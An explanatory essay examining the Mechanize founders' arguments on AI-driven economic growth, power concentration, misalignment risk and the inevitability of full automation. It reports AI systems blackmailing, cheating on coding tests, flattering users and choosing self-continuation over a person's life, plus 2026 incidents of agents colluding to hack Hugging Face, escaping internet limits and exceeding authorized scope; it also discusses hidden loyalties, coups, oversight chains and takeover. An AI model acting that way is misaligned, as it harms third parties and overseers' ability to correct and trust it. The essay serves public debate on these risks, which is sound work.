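Countries that trade with one another grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if all the other countries traded with one another, they would together outgrow it. In Forethought's model, a country or bloc can outgrow the rest of the world only if it starts with more than half of world output. Forethought considers it plausible that the United States would reach that share after developing advanced AI. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

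No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Forethought imagines output falling to a third of its previous level everywhere. A country with more than half of world output would keep that share after such a fall, and it could threaten to cut off trade to get favorable terms, or gradually separate from the others. Besiroglu accepted in the interview that the United States might embargo a country whose economy was growing explosively. He said such growth would also give other countries a reason to copy that country's rules.

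Forethought considers the spread of technology a better reason to expect smaller economies to keep up, because copying is easier than discovering. Foreign companies can train their own models on the output of AI systems they buy, and they can reverse-engineer imported chips and robots. Most of the world's workers and factories are also outside the United States. American AI companies would profit from, say, directing German workers in German factories, and the robots built there would be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make.

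Forethought thinks that would take a large and well-coordinated effort. The most likely version is that the United States and its allies extend today's chip controls against authoritarian countries. A commenter on a forum copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AIs had replaced the human researchers who know the secrets. That would protect a laboratory's algorithms, but it would do less to protect products that customers can examine.

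The Forethought essay deliberately leaves out military action. Patel asked Erdil whether a one-year lead during explosive growth would be enough to win a war. Erdil doubted that a country would take the risk, and suggested that even the missiles China had in 1990, or Russia in 1970 or 1980, might be enough to deter an attack today. Nuclear deterrence makes conquest less likely, but it would also make it harder to stop a country that was peacefully outgrowing the others.

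A single company would have a harder task. By the figures in Forethought's essay, a company with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of factories and equipment would have to double them every month for nine months to overtake the $400 trillion owned by everyone else. Forethought estimates one doubling a year soon after human-level AI. At that rate the company would need almost nine years, even if everyone else's holdings did not grow, and its government would have every reason to intervene. In a later note in the essay, Forethought considers faster doubling more plausible for a company whose software had already improved itself far beyond the human level.

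A temporary lead could also become permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that used its lead to claim most of the solar system's energy could stay ahead after others matched its technology. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of world output could claim much more than 60 percent of that energy.

### Whether trade and law would hold

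Patel objected to the fourth premise with examples from history. The East India Company took over India even though it traded there and relied on Indian labor. Divisions among the conquerors did not protect Mexico either, since Hernán Cortés conquered it despite having to fight off a Spanish force sent to arrest him. Patel also thought AI systems would coordinate more easily than people, since many are copies of one another. Erdil conceded that AIs running most of the economy could probably take over if they were coordinated and wanted to. He replied that being able to take over does not mean they would, just as the United States could easily invade Guatemala but does not. He was confident mainly because of how existing AI systems behave, which concerns their goals more than the distribution of power.

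Barnett and Besiroglu rely on a theory of war associated with the political scientist James Fearon. War destroys things, so two rational sides should always be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. They fight when they misjudge each other's strength or cannot trust each other to keep a deal. Suppose AI systems and people dispute control of the economy, and a war would cost each side 5 percent of what is at stake. Both sides then prefer the following deals to war:

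| Chance that the AI side would win | Share that people keep |
|---|---|
| 50% | 45–55% |
| 90% | 5–15% |
| 99% | 0–6% |

Peace is possible in every row, but it leaves people with less in each successive row. Patel said that a hopelessly outmatched humanity might accept meager concessions without a fight. Besiroglu answered that a peaceful outcome would be much less worrying, and that people could benefit from access to a far larger economy.

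The table also shows why a deal might fail. If people thought the AI side's chance of winning would rise from 50 to 90 percent, they would expect to keep at most 15 percent later, while fighting now would be worth 45 percent. A deal would require the AI side to promise not to use its future strength, and people might have no way to hold it to that promise. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that such commitment problems are especially likely between AI and people. It argues that misjudgments of strength are also especially likely, because AI's abilities are hard to measure.

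A commenter on *Consider granting AIs freedom* objected that some of these negotiated solutions are extortion. An AI that could start a pandemic might demand money not to, then demand more soon afterwards. Barnett replied that people rarely profit from harming others because societies punish those who try. But punishment works only while the rest of society is stronger than the offender and its allies. The fourth premise therefore holds only as long as the first three prevent any group from becoming too strong to punish.

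### Owners of capital

All four premises could be true even if most people had little power, because the premises concern whether one AI system, company or country can dominate the others. For example, all four would hold in a world of a thousand rival companies staffed by AI and owned by a few families.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that full automation would by default make wealth ever more unequal. Today, a shortage of workers lowers the return on each additional machine, which limits how much richer owners of capital can become than everyone else. Full automation would remove this limit, and nearly all income would go to these owners. Families that save more or earn higher returns would then keep increasing their share of wealth.

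Small differences in returns and saving rates would add up quickly at high growth rates. Suppose one family has $10 million, earns 20 percent a year and saves four-fifths of it, while another has $100,000, earns 15 percent and saves half. The first fortune grows by 16 percent a year and the second by 7.5 percent. After 20 years, the first is about 460 times as large as the second, up from 100 times.

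Besiroglu described much the same process to Patel, saying that faster change would give more influence to people who care more about the future, because they save more and invest well. Trammell and Patel would respond with progressive taxes on capital, coordinated between countries so that owners could not avoid them by moving their wealth. Inequality would also grow more slowly if heirs spent their fortunes or divided them among many children, as they often have.

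Erdil and his colleagues may still be right that most people would become much richer. But a family that lives comfortably on government payments depends on whoever decides whether to continue them, and it has little bargaining power if the payments stop.

### Rulers who need fewer people

Governments have usually needed their citizens' work, taxes and military service. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that AI could remove this dependence. They compare the effect to the resource curse, in which a state funded by oil revenue has little reason to educate its people or listen to them. A government that collected most of its revenue from automated companies would be in a similar position. Norway, the usual counterexample, remained a democracy after becoming rich from oil, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. Drago and Laine want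 to spread AI tools widely among individuals and strengthen democratic institutions before people lose their economic importance.

Ordinary people's value as soldiers may protect them even more than their value as workers. In an online discussion of the Mechanize founders' October 2025 essay, one commenter argued that rulers had always needed ordinary people's labor and had still treated them badly for most of history. In this commenter's view, treatment improved when firearms made mass armies decisive, and it will get worse again when AI weapons make such armies useless. Another participant replied that modern armies, though small, are already strong enough to suppress most unrest, and that economic interests and culture help restrain them. If so, automated weapons would remove only one of several restraints, though automating the economy would weaken the economic one at about the same time.

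In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the most abrupt way AI could concentrate power. A coup has always required many people to cooperate, and soldiers and officials can refuse. A head of state could replace them with AI systems that obey only one person. A developer could secretly train its systems to keep serving its own leaders after an army or ministry starts using them. A small group could also have exclusive access to the systems best at planning, persuasion or hacking.

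Broad automation could make a coup easier. Thousands of companies and government departments might use copies of a few models, and if one of those models had a hidden loyalty, all its copies would serve the same person or group, whichever organization used them. That would weaken the third premise, that AI systems work for many owners. Davidson and his co-authors recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, having outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and giving several parties access to the most powerful abilities.

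The last recommendation conflicts with the reasons for restricting dangerous systems. Keeping a powerful hacking tool from the public makes it harder for criminals to use, but it also gives whoever controls access an advantage that nobody else can easily check. Giving courts, legislatures and rival agencies access would reduce this advantage without releasing the tool to everyone.

A coup could also affect competition between countries. Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world notes that a group that had seized power could use obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy. The group could then block the sales that would otherwise spread technology abroad, which a divided democracy would struggle to do.

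### Gradual loss of influence

People could also lose power without a coup or any plan to exclude them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. As AI takes over these roles, the institutions have less reason to respond to what people want.

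The process reinforces itself. Companies that depend less on human workers can use their profits to lobby for rules that suit automated business, and those rules speed up automation. Each decision can be sensible for whoever makes it. A company that keeps people in charge of every important decision will be slower than a competitor that doesn't, and a government may fear that keeping people in charge will put it behind a rival state.

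Spreading power among many competing companies and countries offers no protection here and may make the problem worse, because none of them can slow down alone without falling behind its competitors. A single dominant power could choose to keep people involved, although it would be dangerous for other reasons.

The proponents of broad automation accept much of this description but judge it differently. Besiroglu thinks it could be good for people if AI gradually came to determine more of what happens in the world, and he would gladly live in an advanced world he could not fully understand. Erdil doubts that, even without AI, biological humans would make all the important decisions forever. Barnett distinguishes violent disempowerment, which he considers wrong, from a voluntary transfer of power through law and trade, which he thinks would probably be good or at least neutral.

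Whether such a transfer is voluntary depends on the choices people have. A worker whose skills no longer earn a living, or a country that would fall behind if it refused, can agree to each step without having a good alternative. Retired people are a more hopeful example, because they have little economic bargaining power, yet in many democracies they vote in large numbers and governments protect their pensions. But the officials, judges and police who uphold their rights are still people, many of whom expect to retire too.

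In the interview with Patel, Erdil discussed a different long-term danger, an economy full of AI workers that suffer. As a precaution, he suggested building society's capacity to step in if it noticed something going wrong, though he called the idea "nebulous" and said he did not know how to do it. The same capacity would be the main defense against gradual disempowerment, and people would have to build it while governments and companies still depended on them.

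## How these forecasts treat the risk of misaligned AI

The growth forecasts behind the broad-automation view mostly assume that AI systems do the work their owners want. In GATE, for example, digital workers do whatever tasks AI is able to do. In their 2023 review, Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledged that AI might be too unreliable to work unsupervised, but they treated this only as something that could limit growth. In their podcast, Erdil and Barnett focus on economic forces and many separate agents rather than on stories about a single all-powerful AI or a choice between utopia and doom.

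Researchers call an AI system misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. The effect of misalignment on growth would depend on whether people noticed it. If they did, they would have to keep checking AI's work, which would limit growth like any other task left to people. Unnoticed misalignment would not slow growth at first, because factories run by misaligned systems would add to output like any others. Rapid growth would therefore not show that the systems were safe.

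The founders of Mechanize argued for the safety of AI systems in November 2025, in their reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares expect current training methods to give AI systems preferences that nobody can predict and that almost certainly conflict with ours. In their view, once such systems are more powerful than people, the systems would kill everyone as a side effect of getting what they want.

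### Whether training produces the intended goals

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution. Nobody watching natural selection act on early humans could have predicted that their descendants would love ice cream, and the two think a trained AI's goals are just as hard to foresee.

Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution had much less control over the result than gradient descent, the standard method of training AI, does. Evolution could select only genes, which contain nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent directly adjusts every connection in a neural network, which they think makes it more like learning in a brain. For example, a child who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very likely come to believe it too.

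A commenter on a forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay answered that being able to change every connection is not the same as controlling the outcome. Developers choose a simple measure of success, and a fixed rule changes the connections to improve the score. The measure and the rule are simple enough to fit easily into DNA. In a point-by-point reply on LessWrong, S.K. also doubts the example of the child, since strict upbringings have never stopped people from having sex outside marriage.

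Barnett and colleagues argue that you get what you train for, and they are right that gradient descent fits a model's behavior closely to its training. But different goals can produce the same behavior in training. Developers train models to score well with a grader, and a model that has learned to exploit graders behaves just like one that has learned to write correct code until it meets a flawed test.

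Researchers knew about this problem, which they call reward hacking, long before language models. Another commenter on the forum copy recalled a 1998 experiment with a simulated cyclist. The cyclist earned rewards for riding toward a target and received no penalty for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

### Whether AI's failures are alien

Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behavior as evidence of "alien drives", including Claude Opus 4 using blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on programming tasks, and ChatGPT flattering its users excessively. Other models chose to let a person die in a fictional scenario so that they could keep running. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behavior is rare and recognizably human. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favor making people more intelligent, and should therefore accept superintelligent AIs that are morally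 similar to people.

S.K. gives examples of AI behavior that is harder to call human. OpenAI's GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it online. S.K. also argues that AIs can behave strangely without a hostile user. Grok, xAI's chatbot, began calling itself "MechaHitler" after xAI staff apparently told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

However, AI could be dangerous without being alien. One commenter on the forum copy would expect disaster even from a single superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences. Another participant objected that this is no longer Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. That is true, but the commenter's argument matters more for an economy that depends on AI. Barnett and colleagues make a good case against one theory of AI systems' goals, but it offers little reassurance about what such systems would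 do with more power.

Broad automation also makes rare failures more important. If AI systems did a billion tasks a day and one in a million went badly wrong, there would be a thousand serious failures a day. A society could live with small, unrelated failures, as it lives with car crashes, but it would be much worse off if many copies of one model failed in the same way at once.

### What good behavior proves

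Barnett and colleagues mainly object that nobody can test Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in training, and they rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this weak evidence, because companies train their models to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could doubt anyone's friendliness in the same way. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison the office, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

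In April 2024, Barnett reported that he had tested GPT-4 for dozens of hours and found it more law-abiding, thoughtful and ethical than a large fraction of people, even in unusual thought experiments that it had almost certainly never seen. He concluded that alignment, the task of giving AI the intended goals, would probably be "somewhat easy".

S.K. answers that no existing model could take over or even survive without people, so a model with hostile goals would gain nothing by trying. Leading models can also probably detect when someone is testing them. Both theories would therefore predict good behavior.

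How much it proves depends on how well a dangerous model could hide. Suppose someone starts with a 20 percent belief that a model has dangerous goals, and thinks a harmless model has a 99 percent chance of behaving well for a year. After a year of good behavior, that person should believe the following:

| Chance that a dangerous model would behave well for a year | Remaining chance that the model is dangerous |
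|---|---|
| 95% | 19% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 10% | 2% |

Good behavior is strong evidence about a model's goals when the model is too clumsy to hide them, but weak evidence when the model is more capable. The comparison with a coworker is limited in a similar way, because people have long experience of coworkers, including many who could have harmed them and did not, but no experience of AI systems that could take over.

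In an earlier forum exchange, a critic told Barnett that a player can be sure of losing to a strong chess program even without predicting its moves. Barnett replied that the comparison assumes a contest between all people and all AIs that only one side can win. He does not expect such a contest, so his optimism about misaligned AI depends partly on power staying dispersed.

He also wants anyone who is confident of disaster to predict something that should happen before it. This is reasonable, because governments can't use a theory to decide when to act if it predicts nothing distinctive until the last moment. But a commenter on the forum copy pointed out that a danger could be real even if it appears only in very capable systems.

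### The authors' probabilities

Of the three, only Barnett attached numbers to these risks in the exchanges described here, and the joint essay contains none. In one forum comment, he put the chance that AI suddenly takes over and quickly kills everyone in the single digits. He put the chance of human extinction or loss of power by any route higher, but didn't specify a number. In another comment, he put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20 percent if there is no global pause, and wrote that several people at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute seemed to put it above 80 percent.

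Erdil told Patel that many people assume AI systems will become misaligned once they are superintelligent, and that he did not see the evidence for this. He did not give a numerical estimate of the risk.

Barnett and colleagues think the most plausible dangers are those with precedents in today's systems, such as reward hacking and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). They call both concerning, but far from near-certain extinction.

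A probability below 20 percent can still be very high for such an outcome. S.K. argues that a 20 percent chance of genocide would be reason enough not to build superintelligent AI, even if the alternative were an 80 percent chance of utopia. Barnett sets a much looser limit. In 2024, he wrote that he probably would not cure aging if doing so raised the probability of extinction by about 40 percentage points. The two sides therefore disagree about both how large the risk is and how much risk is acceptable.

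### Trial and correction

Barnett and colleagues expect people to make AI safe the way they made cars and planes safe, by releasing a version, watching what goes wrong and fixing it in the next one. Yudkowsky and Soares think this will fail because developers can practice only on systems too weak to take over, and the methods must then work on the first attempt with a system strong enough to do so.

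Barnett and colleagues instead expect a long middle range. They imagine parents using genetic engineering to make each generation more intelligent. The enhanced humans might eventually be able to defeat everyone else, but people would have many generations to notice problems. Barnett and colleagues also point to OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-5, which became much more controllable as the company found faults and patched them.

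Yudkowsky and Soares compare slow AI progress to raising hostile dragons, which will roast their keepers once they are big enough, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues dismiss the comparison because dragons do not exist, but its point is serious, because slow progress helps only if faults show up while the system is still weak.

S.K. illustrates this with AI 2027, in which the fictional company also improves its systems one version at a time. Its researchers don't notice that one version is misaligned because they can no longer read its reasoning, and they discover the problem only in a more dangerous successor. AI 2027 concedes that people will find such faults much more easily if AI systems still reason in mostly honest English at that stage.

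Barnett responds to the problem of hidden faults by arguing that judging work is usually easier than doing it. People could check a system slightly smarter than themselves, then use it to help check a smarter one, and so on. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that, if so, GPT-2 should be able to oversee GPT-4 through a chain of models of intermediate size. He cited experiments in which such a chain helped with chess puzzles but not with judging a chatbot's answers.

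Small losses at each link would also add up. If each system passed on 95 percent of the intended goals, only about 60 percent would remain after ten links. These numbers are illustrative, and developers could repair some of the losses along the way only if they could detect them.

To correct a faulty system, people must also be able to withdraw it. In the earlier rough calculation with GATE's settings, AI that did 30 percent of tasks raised output by about 70 percent. Turning it off would cut output by about 40 percent, even if every worker could return to an old job at once. Wide deployment therefore makes people more reluctant to switch off a faulty system, although it also helps them discover the faults.

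Slow change can also end badly without any deception. In a 2023 comment, Barnett described a scenario in which AI systems take over nearly all work within one to ten years and at first serve people willingly. Their values then drift until they decide to stop listening to people, who lose power or die out. In 2025, he wrote that this was still his best guess at how things could go wrong. The scenario resembles gradual disempowerment, and fixing faults in individual systems might not prevent it.

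### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's real systems during a test of their hacking ability. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

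Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests since April, according to Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

In response, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported, and Anthropic wrote in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On September 20, another OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. Reuters reported later that month that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

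Barnett and colleagues could read these events as support for trial and correction. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been seeking a high score rather than power, and the founders had named reward hacking as a risk. The agents' abilities also fell in the middle range that the founders predicted, since they could break into a company but could not stop OpenAI from containing them. Outside investigators examined the events, and OpenAI withheld a faulty model from the public.

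Critics can point to how late the companies acted. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, three days after it ended, and OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20. Anthropic's disclosure came at least three months after its first incident. Critics can also point out that the September incident happened after OpenAI had paused training and strengthened its controls.

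The attack on Hugging Face also bears on Erdil's doubt that AI systems would act together as a group. Hundreds of agents acted together without permission, though about 500 others did not join in. Those that took part were all taking the same test for the same company, so the attack is weaker evidence about AI systems that work for rival owners.

Tests by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute count more directly against the idea that each generation is easier to control. The Next Web reported that an early version of GPT-6 Astra, running in a simulation without OpenAI's safeguards against hacking, completed an unrequested attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures count only completed attacks, so Astra may have been better at finishing attacks rather than more likely to start them. But a more skilled model does more damage when it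 oversteps, so developers have to improve its restraint at least as fast as its abilities.

So far, people have been able to correct AI systems that caused real harm. These incidents cannot show whether people could correct systems that are able to resist, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

### If progress speeds up

METR published its findings about six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. If AI progress were ten times faster, developers would make more than a year of today's progress in those six weeks. They might have replaced the agents with much more capable ones before anyone had explained what the old ones did.

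The founders' arguments would hold up unevenly in such a case:

| Argument | With slow, wide deployment | With a fast software loop in one laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Training shapes behavior directly | Applies | Applies if later systems learn in a similar way |
| Failures so far look human | Applies | Weaker if later systems learn less from human writing |
| Good behavior is evidence of good goals | Evidence builds up with each version | Evidence soon goes out of date |
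| People can correct faults as they appear | Many rounds of correction | Few rounds, mostly inside one company |
| Trade, law and rival AIs restrain each system | Applies while power stays dispersed | Fails if one system gets far ahead |

Greenblatt, now chief scientist at Redwood Research, expects an outcome closer to the last column. According to a summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), he thinks AI could fully automate its own research by 2030 or 2031 and then make four or five years of progress in one year. He worries that reward hacking could grow into catastrophic misalignment, and he puts the chance of some form of AI takeover by 2040 at roughly 35 to 40 percent.

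His figure and Barnett's are for different events, so the gap between them does not measure their disagreement. Both men take reward hacking seriously, and much of their disagreement is about how much time people would have to correct it. The founders' optimism therefore relies heavily on their doubts about a software-only singularity. Without those doubts, it would rest mainly on the arguments about training and about how AI systems have behaved so far.

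### Barnett on the moral standing of AIs

Barnett also takes a less negative view of a world after an AI takeover than many people who worry about one. In 2024, he wrote that even AIs with goals unlike ours would probably be conscious, and that they would share many human moral concepts because they would have learned from human writing. He considers their moral value comparable to that of people.

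He sets out his reasons in *A reflection on the posts I have written in the last few months*. He thinks advanced AIs are likely to have interests that matter morally, and that discounting them because the AIs run on silicon or came from training instead of natural selection would be arbitrary. He relies partly on functionalism, the theory that a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. Someone who thinks only living things can be conscious would reject this premise.

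In *AI welfare vs. AI rights*, Barnett (2025) complains that people who care about AIs have mostly wanted to protect them from harm. He wants more attention to rights that could give AIs legal autonomy and freedom.

One reader of Barnett's reflection accused him of sometimes implying that human extinction might be fine if AIs led better lives. Barnett rejected this, calling the death of every human "a devastating tragedy" and writing that he did not want AI to forcibly replace him or anyone else. But he does not think human extinction caused by AI would destroy everything of value in the future, because, unlike an asteroid that killed everyone, it could leave behind a civilization of AIs.

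Barnett's moral view affects what he would give up to prevent extinction. If extinction meant the loss of all future value, even a slight reduction in the risk could justify almost any sacrifice today. He thinks the loss would be smaller, so he gives more weight to people alive now who would miss out on better medicine if AI came later. His moral view does not make a takeover less likely, and a reader can reject it and still accept the founders' arguments about training.

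Another reader argued that even someone who values AIs as much as people should want to take time to make them cooperative. Barnett doubted that people would use the time well and feared the surveillance and coercion that a pause might require.

Barnett's support for AI rights is also hard to reconcile with trial and correction, which he and his co-founders rely on for safety. Developers correct a faulty system by retraining or replacing it, and a right to autonomy could limit both. Barnett would still restrain any person or AI that threatened violence. But if an AI accountant learned to falsify its results, its owner would want to retrain it even though it threatened nobody with violence.

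## The claim that full automation is inevitable and should be hastened

Slowing AI down could give people more time to correct faulty systems, but the founders of Mechanize think it would only postpone full automation. In their October 2025 essay *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. They think the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about.

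Scholars call the idea that technology follows its own path and society has to adapt technological determinism. The essay applies it to AI in six steps:

1. Inventions appear soon after their prerequisites exist.
2. Societies that have never met develop much the same tools.
3. Bans last only when a technology has good substitutes or its benefits come slowly.
4. Full automation has no good substitute, and its benefits would be large and quick.
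5. Full automation will therefore come, whatever people decide.
6. It will be good for people, so they should bring it about sooner.

The first five steps are claims about how the world works. The sixth is a value judgment, and it doesn't follow from the others.

### From shared inventions to a fixed future

Barnett and colleagues support the first step with cases of simultaneous discovery. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminum. On February 14, 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. The sociologist Robert Merton considered such discoveries the normal pattern in science. Barnett and colleagues also estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, about two years before OpenAI trained it in 2022.

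These cases show that an invention rarely depends on one inventor. They are weaker evidence that a society cannot hold an invention back, because nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult.

Drago argues in *Technocalvinism* that AI itself arrived early because of particular choices. Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, although keeping it secret might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donors who expected no return. Drago thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. "Decades" is a guess, but it seems plausible that Google could have delayed general AI by several years if it had kept its research secret.

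To support the second step, the founders compare the Aztecs with the Spanish. After more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies. Drago replies that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts. *Human agency at stake*, an essay by the forum user senyakk, agrees with the founders that automation is inevitable, but shows that a technology can go unused for a long time. It gives the example of Cornelius Drebbel, who built a navigable submarine in 1620, almost two centuries before anyone used such vessels in combat.

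Societies can converge over thousands of years and still adopt the same tool centuries apart, so the comparison with the Aztecs offers little help in forecasting the next few decades.

### Four attempts at control

The third step depends on how well governments have controlled earlier technologies.

| Technology | Result of attempts at control | The founders' explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Nearly ended in the United States | Coal, gas and other sources do the same job |
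| Nuclear weapons | Many countries built them anyway | Nothing else is nearly as powerful |
| Human cloning | No use so far | Any advantage would take decades or centuries |
| Strong encryption | American controls collapsed within five years | The software spread over the internet |

Countries could give up nuclear power because they had other ways to make electricity. But Drago points out that people can create substitutes. Renewable energy could not compete with fossil fuels until governments and investors paid for its development. Whether a technology has a good substitute therefore depends partly on earlier choices.

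Nuclear weapons are the founders' best example, though only nine countries have them. In an online discussion of the essay, one critic noted that the world has fewer warheads than at the Cold War peak and that countries have refrained from using them. Governments failed to prevent the invention but have limited its spread and use. The difference between invention and use matters especially for full automation, which requires companies to use AI in nearly every job. Barnett and colleagues concede that governments may be able to delay or regulate the use of a powerful technology.

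The founders call cloning an apparent counterexample, but add that it has been feasible for only about one generation. Another participant in the discussion thought that cloning the most gifted scientists could give a country an immense advantage. The founders are right that the gains would be slow, since the clones would take decades to grow up. Still, a generation is far longer than most delays people now propose for AI.

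Encryption is a poor analogy for the most advanced AI, because anyone can copy encryption software at almost no cost, while training a leading model takes huge data centers and chips from a few suppliers. The analogy fits open models better, since nobody can recall them after release.

A commenter cited silk as an example of successful control over something very profitable. Chinese rulers apparently threatened to execute anyone who revealed how to make it, and China kept its near-monopoly for centuries. China eventually lost the monopoly, as the founders would expect, and secrets spread faster now. These cases suggest that rivals usually obtain a technology that offers large advantages, but the delay can range from a few years to several centuries.

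### Whether anything could count against the thesis

Drago accuses the founders of changing their claim. They first write that technologies in general emerge almost spontaneously, then limit the claim to technologies with quick, overwhelming advantages. He calls the narrower claim unfalsifiable because it judges whether a technology had such advantages only by whether people adopted it.

Barnett and colleagues hold their opponents to a stricter standard than they apply to themselves. In their reply to Yudkowsky and Soares a month later, they wrote that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes testable predictions only about future superintelligent AI. A forecast that full automation will come eventually, with no date, has much the same weakness because it is compatible with any delay.

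People who claim that full automation is inevitable could make the claim testable by saying in advance what counts as a decisive advantage and how long people would have to resist automation to prove them wrong. For example, they might predict that once AI can do a job at half the cost of a person, no major economy will keep it out of that job for more than 20 years.

MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* gives the example of household refrigerators, which run on electric motors instead of burning gas because the electric power industry influenced buyers decades ago. The founders can accept this under the narrower claim, since gas and electric refrigerators do the same job. But then their thesis does not determine which of the competing designs people will use.

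### Timing, order and the route taken

Mechanize, the founders' company, can hasten full automation only if the date depends on what people do, in which case other people can delay it. Drago compares the founders to Karl Marx, who called revolution a law of history and still wrote a pamphlet urging workers to revolt. The founders' position is consistent, because they accept that people can affect the timing, but they can't use inevitability as a reason to hurry.

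People can also influence the order in which technologies arrive. Drago sees no reason why cyberattack tools must come before defensive ones, and wants developers to build the defenses first, a strategy known as differential technological development. He applies the same idea to work through his company, Workshop Labs, which is developing AI systems that each serve one person and use that person's knowledge.

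Drago thinks such tools could improve quickly because individual users outnumber companies that want to automate jobs. But he warns that developers must build them while ordinary people still have money to spend. Barnett and colleagues reply that a better vacuum still needs someone to push it, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. In the long run, Drago's tools can compete only where a person adds more value than they cost. He admits he can't guarantee this, but his case for putting protections first doesn't depend on it.

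In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller accepts a good deal of technological determinism, arguing, for example, that plow farming produced more patriarchal societies than hoe farming because it made physical strength more valuable. But Keller is less optimistic than the founders and, like Drago and Laine in *The Intelligence Curse*, worries about governments that no longer need their citizens' work.

Keller also thinks that how an outcome comes about matters, even when the outcome itself is fixed. Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia gained independence gradually, while in India the process displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands. A forum essay makes a similar argument about Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be false. His decision did not change which technologies were possible, but it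 may have prevented a nuclear war.

Another critic thinks the founders ignore the possibility that humanity will get better at acting deliberately. The critic argues that societies coordinate poorly now but are slowly learning, and that a civilization able to act on shared intentions could choose which technologies to develop. A commenter replied that this might take 100 to 500 years, while the problems of AI will arrive within 10 to 50.

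### Pauses and agreements in 2026

A small test of this disagreement came on July 28, 2026, when 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they wanted these tools in case a slowdown became necessary.

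Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signers turned to the government because each laboratory fears falling behind if it slows down alone. The founders' argument rests on this same competitive pressure. But the signers were trying to change that pressure by acting together, a possibility that the image of a stream leaves out.

Amodei (2026) went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. Now, he argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments, but he did not propose halting training.

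Altman supported the Anthropic CEO's call for the AI industry to slow down and promised to admit evaluators too. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but expected research to continue while companies withheld new abilities from the public.

Governments were less willing to slow down. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. Amodei himself insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

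Companies and governments still showed some restraint. OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused part of their training for weeks after their agents' attacks, OpenAI later shelved a model, and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House accord. The United States and China also took steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

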